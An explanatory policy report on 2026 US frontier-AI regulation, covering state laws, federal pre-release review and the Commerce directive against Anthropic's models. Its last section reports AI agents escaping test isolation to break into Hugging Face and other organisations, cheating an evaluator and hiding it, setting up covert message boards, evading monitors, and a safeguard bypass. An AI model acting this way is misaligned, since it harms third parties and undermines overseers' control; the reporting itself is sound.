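California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The legal grounds listed on the complaint's cover are the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Bonta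 wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta was able to sue without a special AI statute, as supporters of a light touch can point out. But he sued four months after the attack, and he accuses OpenAI in the complaint of answering his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. SB 1047 would have entitled him to the full safety protocol and the auditor's full report on request. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of what they publish for five years but gives him no similar right to see them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans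 for Responsible Innovation (ARI), had predicted this weakness. It argued that without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Whether the law slowed anything

SB 53 has not visibly slowed releases. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and Anthropic previewed Mythos in the spring. Delays in the following months had other causes, including a federal intervention and the agent incidents. The law's text gives little reason to expect delays, because it lets a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, inside the technical document it would have issued anyway.

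Investors have also stayed in California. The state drew $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The article describes this sum as both about 90 per cent of American venture capital and three times the total for all other states. These two comparisons are inconsistent, but either would be a very large share.

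These facts are good evidence that a disclosure law puts little burden on companies. They are weak evidence about the effects of SB 1047, because SB 53 left out the clauses most likely to cause delay. Under SB 53, a company can publish a report on a risky model and release the model the same day. Under SB 1047, it would first have had to decide whether a court might later call the risk unreasonable, which could have led it to delay the release.

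How long a developer would have waited depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training compute for a model that earns $500 million in profit each month, and sees a 2 per cent chance that a court will one day find a first violation. The expected fine is 2 per cent of $100 million, or $2 million, so avoiding it would justify a delay of about three hours. If the same court might also award $50 billion in damages, the expected cost rises by $1 billion, and a two-month delay would be worthwhile if it removed the risk. Either SB 1047's opponents or its supporters could have been right about its effect on pace, depending on how seriously companies took the damages.

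### Liability as an instrument

Liability is attractive because the state doesn't have to know which safeguards work. A regulator that writes a test into law has to revise it as models change, while a court judges after the fact whether the company was careful. A developer with a safe model can release it without waiting for approval. The company also knows its own model better than any agency does, so it makes sense to give it a financial reason to be careful.

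This works less well for the largest harms, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. If a model could do $1 trillion of damage and its developer is worth $100 billion, the developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and its financial incentive to prevent the damage is correspondingly weaker. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would reduce it, but only up to the sum insured.

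Liability is also hard to prove. When an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the victim may never learn which model it was, and the developer will blame the attacker. SB 1047 would have addressed part of this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, could be traced to the model. It would also have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers. Its yearly audits would have produced evidence of carelessness before any harm occurred, so the audits and the liability clauses depended on each other more than the 2024 debate suggested.

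### New York, Illinois and the auditing bills

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended act drops the ban, follows SB 53 closely and caps fines at $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, shorter than SB 53's, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislatures of both California and New York passed bans on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, but the governors' objections kept those bans from taking effect.

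Illinois has gone further on verification. Its SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The yearly audits begin in 2028, and models may advance a great deal before then. This seems to worry the sponsors of the three state laws too. In September 2026 Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with outside verification, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments would act.

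California has also returned to auditing. Auditing was among the subjects of the bills its legislature passed in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and Newsom signed one, SB 1119, that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Another bill, AB 1405, would create a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm.

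The original SB 813 offered companies legal certainty in return for outside checks, a bargain that neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 contained. Its weakness was that developers would choose among certifiers, so a certifier that turned clients away would lose business to a more lenient one unless the state withdrew the lenient one's status. The state would need its own experts to do that.

### The patchwork objection

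The main argument against these laws is that each state could write its own version, so a company would face different definitions, deadlines and forms for the same model. Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size, so the burden would fall hardest on small companies. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz called such a patchwork "cataclysmic" and said it would weaken the United States against China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz praised SB 53's provisions for start-ups but warned that its approach could slow innovation and entrench the largest companies.

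The objection is weaker when applied only to the frontier laws. Only three states have such laws, and SB 53 exempts small companies from most of its requirements. Where the laws' requirements overlap, a developer can satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest, for instance by sending every incident report within 72 hours. The trade association's $600 billion estimate is not a useful guide to the costs of these laws.

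A deliberately high guess is that complying with SB 53 would take 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million line and 0.1 per cent for one with $10 billion. The expense would not noticeably delay a frontier model at either company, though it would be a noticeable cost for the smaller one.

The objection is stronger when state laws are stricter. One document can satisfy three disclosure laws, but if three states could each block a release, the strictest would decide for the whole country. SB 1047 would have come close to giving California's courts that power. Voters in other states would have had no say, which is a better argument for a federal rule than the burden of paperwork.

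California applied the same reasoning to its own cities and counties in SB 53, which overrides any local rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own. OpenAI (2025) had asked Newsom to go further and have the state treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

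OpenAI has since changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" by requiring monitoring during training, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Developers would have to look for attempts by models to get around other companies' security controls. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes the company's approach as "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis of a national one. The request suggests that OpenAI does not expect a patchwork of state laws to be ruinously expensive, although a large developer can also bear new duties more easily than its smaller rivals.

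### The federal campaign and the states' reply

Washington has tried to stop the state laws without replacing them with a federal one. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in July 2025, the moratorium's supporters tried to attach preemption to that year's defence bill. Trump could not repeal state statutes by executive order, so Executive Order 14365, which he signed that December, relied on lawsuits and the threat to broadband funds. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace state rules. SB 53 took effect as planned, three weeks after the order.

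Pressure worked better on a bill that had not yet passed, Utah's HB 286, which died after the White House's letter of February 2026. The bill had a Republican sponsor in a Republican state. It would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and it would have protected whistleblowers. These are mostly disclosure duties like those in SB 53, so the administration was opposing even light state regulation. Judging state regulation only by the laws in force could also be misleading, because other legislators may have dropped similar bills without any public letter.

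State officials respond that Congress has not regulated AI itself. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to take no action on AI while telling states not to act either. In late 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose preempting state AI laws in the defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. They acknowledged AI's promise but stressed its risks, especially to children.

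Many supporters of state laws would accept a federal one but disagree about what it should say. Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, while Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it too weak without verification. The FRONTIER Act would combine stronger federal duties with a preemption clause. If Congress instead adopted SB 53's text and preempted all other state laws, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one took place.

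## Federal pre-release review and the order that withdrew Claude Fable 5, June 2026

While it was opposing state AI laws, the Trump administration twice intervened in how frontier developers supply models to their customers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites companies to let the government examine their strongest models before release. This is about the mildest form that pre-release review can take. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive against two Anthropic models released three days earlier, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. The directive amounted to a licensing rule for a single company, and the government imposed it without any law written for AI.

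### The voluntary review

Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it hours before the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called him. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the abandoned draft also described the review as voluntary. The biggest change was to the review's maximum length, which the signed order cut from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

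The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays down this procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
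4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order does not limit how long the public waits after that, so the release could be delayed by more than 30 days. The delay could also be close to zero, because developers already spend weeks testing a model before launch and could let government testers work alongside them.

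The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the review would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The order also counts the 30 days back from a planned release, so it does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

The clause on licensing provides only that nothing in the section on frontier models may "be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials cannot cite that section as the source of such a power. But the order's general provisions leave intact the powers that other laws give agencies. Commerce relied on such a law ten days later.

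### The unpublished framework

Officials had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. A month later the companies were relying largely on their memory of it, people involved told Axios (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026).

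Outsiders know the framework's contents mostly from Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), which drew on people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either. One source told Axios that the government in effect expects a developer to know when it is building a frontier model. Open models are exempt, which is hard to defend on safety grounds because a review of an open model could help only before release. The exemption does little harm as long as the most capable models are all closed.

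Under the leaked terms, employees would have only limited access to the model during the 30 days, and it would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. This provision matters most for the pace of development, but Axios does not specify whose employees it covers. If the limit applies to the developer's researchers, the review would interrupt internal deployment and could delay the next model as well as this one. If it applies only to government staff, it would protect the weights with little burden on the developer.

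Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. This lets the government test roughly what customers will get. But by then the developer will probably have planned a launch, so a serious flaw would be expensive to fix.

A left-right coalition wants the White House to publish the secret framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Only large companies have read it. Semafor found industry concern that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to. A commentator in Semafor's *View* defended the White House, arguing that there is not much to hide. He said that no one can yet certify a model as safe, and that the real use of early access is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities.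 That is a good reason to keep test results and benchmark questions secret, but not the definitions and deadlines that companies need to take part.

### What the reviews have found

The table covers three launches in which the companies described the government's part. Only Google's came after the framework was final.

| Launch | Government's part | Findings made public | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
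| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch | Anthropic reported that no tester had found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly | No announced delay; withdrawal three days later |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release to vetted partners | OpenAI rated the model below its Critical threshold for cyber risk | Full launch postponed; OpenAI expected broader access "in the coming weeks" |
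| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Received early access from Google | Google claimed a leading ability to find and fix software flaws | Google withheld the model from the public on its own initiative |

All of these findings come from the developers. The most detailed concern GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one on its own, according to OpenAI's account in The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. Google said in a blog post quoted by Hürriyet Daily News (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026) that it chose a phased release of Argon to keep the model from hackers while a vetted group of cybersecurity experts tried it.

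GPT-5.6 is the clearest example of how far practice can depart from the order. Under the order, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together after a period of testing. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Kundu (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* that the security concerns came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, and that the criteria for approving a customer were unclear. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote on X that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also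 argued that the arrangement should not become permanent, because it keeps useful tools from businesses and from the people who defend computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

The government has published very little of its own. Its main civilian testers work at a small Commerce Department centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration renamed it in the autumn. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent head as of November. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a federal review has ever found a danger the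 developer had missed, which is the main thing they need to know to judge whether the wait is worthwhile.

### The directive of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

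At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed an "individually-validated license", until further notice, before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. The letter also covered "deemed exports", the export-law term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

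American citizens could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Cyber Security News identified the two provisions cited in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows Commerce to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence use in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

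The Commerce Department can impose this kind of requirement by privately informing one company, as Just Security explained. The government did not publish the order or its basis at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lawyers doubted that export law gave Commerce this power. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers, while the weights stay on a server. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, although each answer is released to a user, Lutnick's letter targeted the models themselves. The essay adds that if Commerce meant to restrict answers users might obtain in future, its own export bureau has held that potential access is not a release. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power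 Over AI Models* (2026) described the use of the law as unprecedented, and members of Congress questioned it in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Commerce withdrew the requirement after 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide whether the law allowed it.

### The dispute over the flaw

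The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic disputed the severity from the start. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration. If so, an attacker who used the bypass this way gained nothing he could not already get from other models.

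Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it had tested, so others with access to Amazon's report could check the claim. It also reported that CAISI's researchers, who had tested both the old and the new safeguards, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". A weakness in Anthropic's case is that it compared models on the examples in Amazon's report, and a determined attacker might have obtained more from a model this capable than those examples show. An official who did not yet know the limits of the bypass had some reason to want a pause while experts investigated.

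Even on that view, the directive was poorly suited to the problem. It left Americans free to use the model, and a bypass works equally well for an American criminal. Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone only because it couldn't separate its users by nationality.

The episode also shows a limit of pre-release review. Government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, yet Amazon's report reached officials within three days of launch. Another 30 days might not have helped. Anthropic thinks that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such bypasses, so the government also needs a procedure for flaws found after release. The August framework did not provide one, because, according to Axios, it contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

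Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion. A common scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over in June. It would not settle who decides when a score is high enough to withdraw a model, and developers are currently helping to write the standard for flaws in their own products.

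### The models' return and the cost to users

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, probably because Anthropic could restrict it to named organisations. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June that ended the requirement for both models. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

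By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised to:

- give designated officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- notify the government quickly of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse;
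- set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and does not present them as conditions for lifting the controls. They still bring the company close to the review that the order had left voluntary. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

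Withdrawing Fable 5 caused less disruption than Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions of people suggests. The model was three days old, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and they could switch to Opus 4.8. Companies whose software called Fable 5 automatically had more to do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised them to trace every such connection, find out which foreign staff could reach the models, and check their contracts before rerouting work to a substitute. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

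The directive also disrupted security work, because organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses lost access to it for two weeks. A smaller problem has outlasted the directive, as the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The directive may also have delayed development. For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not lawfully use Mythos 5 without a licence. At most, part of the staff lost about two weeks of help from one model, which is too little to show up in public measures of progress. The period for comparing Anthropic with its rivals is also short. OpenAI and others kept selling their models while Anthropic could not, but the government limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on the day it began to relax the controls on Anthropic.

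### Intervention without a statute

Supporters of strong regulation can argue from these events that rejecting a licensing law does not keep the government out of release decisions. The administration disclaimed licensing, then imposed a licence requirement ten days later. Anthropic had one evening to respond, no published standard to meet and no written account of the technical evidence.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It also warned that recalling models over narrow flaws would essentially halt new releases throughout the industry. That would happen if officials applied this standard consistently, because every developer's safeguards have such flaws.

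Unpredictable intervention slows AI development more than its duration suggests. A company can plan for a 30-day review by submitting a model early, but it can't plan for a letter that may arrive at any time after launch. Customers may also hesitate to build on a new model that could be withdrawn without warning.

The June directive probably also made it harder for companies to refuse the voluntary review. OpenAI accepted government-approved customers two weeks after a competitor lost its best models. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the process was truly voluntary as an open question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a critic of heavy regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He and Anthropic agree that the process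 is arbitrary, but he wants the government to have less power over AI, while Anthropic wants a law.

However, a law creating a careful procedure for reviewing models would not by itself have prevented the directive. If Congress left the Export Control Reform Act unchanged, a Commerce Secretary could still send the same letter.

### Discretion and favouritism

Opponents of stronger powers can point out that Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of military work, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting the designation in court when the export letter arrived. If officials will punish a company for the terms on which it sells its product, a power to license its models would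 give them a much stronger way to do so.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein described the directive as "standardless" and based on "contested technical facts and personality conflicts". He contrasted it with an essay Dario Amodei had published the same month, which argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after a third-party assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The June directive came with no third-party assessment and no such protection.

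The evidence that officials meant to punish Anthropic is weaker than the evidence that they followed a bad procedure. They restricted OpenAI's next model two weeks later, although OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. They also lifted the controls on Fable 5 once Anthropic had a technical fix. Officials sent OpenAI a request before launch and Anthropic an order after launch, but a request to delay Fable 5 would have come too late because it was already on sale. Both real alarm and hostility towards Anthropic could have motivated them.

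Officials can still favour some companies without being hostile to any. An official who approves customers one at a time, without published criteria, can give one bank or hospital group a powerful defensive tool months before its competitors. The secret framework also risks favouritism, because neither the public nor a company left out of the briefing can check whether officials apply it equally.

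A licensing law could make this worse in one respect, by giving the government a clear power to refuse permission for any release. In June, Commerce had to stretch an old statute, and the legal doubts gave Anthropic some bargaining power. Clear authority would remove those doubts, and a company with a model awaiting approval would hesitate to sue the government or criticise it in public.

Legislators can reduce that danger by requiring published standards and written reasons, treating silence after a deadline as approval, and letting a court review each refusal quickly. They can also choose requirements that leave officials less discretion, such as outside audits. An independent agency would help too, but Commerce's testing centre shows how fragile independence can be. In April the centre hired a director and fired him within days. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff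 had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some thought this might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared the White House would alter or suppress its findings.

The bills now before Congress differ on who could stop a model and what evidence they would need. Any bill that created a fair procedure but kept the export letter available would leave the June problem unsolved, because an official in a hurry would probably use the letter, which is faster.

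## The companies' own pauses after the agent incidents of summer 2026

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began attacking another company. OpenAI stopped training twice, for two weeks in the summer and again in September, though no official ordered it to. Anthropic also suspended some of its work and later postponed training its next model. These pauses are the best evidence so far of how much a frontier developer will slow down when no law requires it to.

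### The incidents and how long they went unnoticed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations on several models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a review before public release, such as the one in Trump's June order, would not have covered it.

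*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who can stop a frontier developer, reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found that no human directed the agents' individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI later rebuilt a service that the agents relied on and erased the message board where they communicated, but a few days after the evaluations resumed they had set up another.

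OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July.

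OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

Anthropic searched for similar cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company. The evaluations dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

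| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 7 to 9 days; about two months from the first signs | 1 day |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems, from April | Up to about three months | At most 9 days |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access, 20 September | Apparently the same day | About 5 days |

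Both companies disclosed the incidents quickly after discovering them, and OpenAI's first report would have met even New York's 72-hour deadline. But a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten the time before discovery, which was by far the longer delay in the first two cases. Outside monitoring or audits might shorten it, provided the auditors saw the relevant records and understood them better than OpenAI's engineers did in May.

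Anthropic's search is also a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, because one company's report led another to find incidents it had overlooked for months. The count is still growing, and by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

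### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses affected one of two stages of training. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a model learns general patterns from very large amounts of data. It then improves through trial and error on tasks in reinforcement learning, where agents gain much of their skill.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
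| OpenAI | Use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet | From July | A more limited way of running code; other work case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training under tighter controls, by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run |
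| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security standards | From August | Some training and tests by 18 August; the rest was to follow as it moved to safer systems |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, from 20 September | Both, on 1 October |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September | – |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer for the training environments | – |
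| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November | Planned for January 2027 |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November | – |

OpenAI took the August measures because of the attack on Hugging Face and its own finding on 7 August that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that during the pause the company isolated untrusted code more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and extended its monitoring of models that use tools. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

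Thirty minutes would be much better than two months, but the monitor can meet that target only if it notices the behaviour at all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* cites 2025 OpenAI research that found that a model that knows it is being watched can learn to hide its intentions in its written reasoning.

The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents used previously unknown flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, so for three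 weeks anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This delays the release, but it need not slow OpenAI's research if staff can keep using the model. The September pause was more restrictive while it lasted because it covered internal use as well as training.

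Anthropic described its summer suspensions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced the company's longest delay, which moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Anthropic had decided that it could not yet align these models (train them to behave as people want) or protect their weights well enough. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

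### The pauses as a test of self-regulation

The pauses took enough computing power and staff to be taken seriously. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it covers. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Many come from the teams that train its models, so the slowdown could outlast the six-week pause. RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), similarly said that moving researchers is a sacrifice on top of the delay.

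The companies also published much more than the law required. OpenAI released a 37-page technical report and invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to write their own, which ran to 91 pages. These reports revealed that OpenAI had missed warnings. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That was more awkward to admit than a badly configured test environment would have been.

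Even so, OpenAI stopped its training only after its agents had broken into another company, although the first signs had appeared in May. After the finding about Astra, by contrast, OpenAI acted on a test result before anyone had misused the model. Anthropic's November delay is the best example of a company acting early, since Amodei writes that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. But by then both companies had spent months dealing with agents that broke into real systems, so the earlier harm still influenced the decision.

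The companies also set the conditions for resuming and judged whether they had met them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That scope left out most of the two months in which the behaviour developed and staff missed it, so for that period the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. In a separate pilot review, the two groups found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

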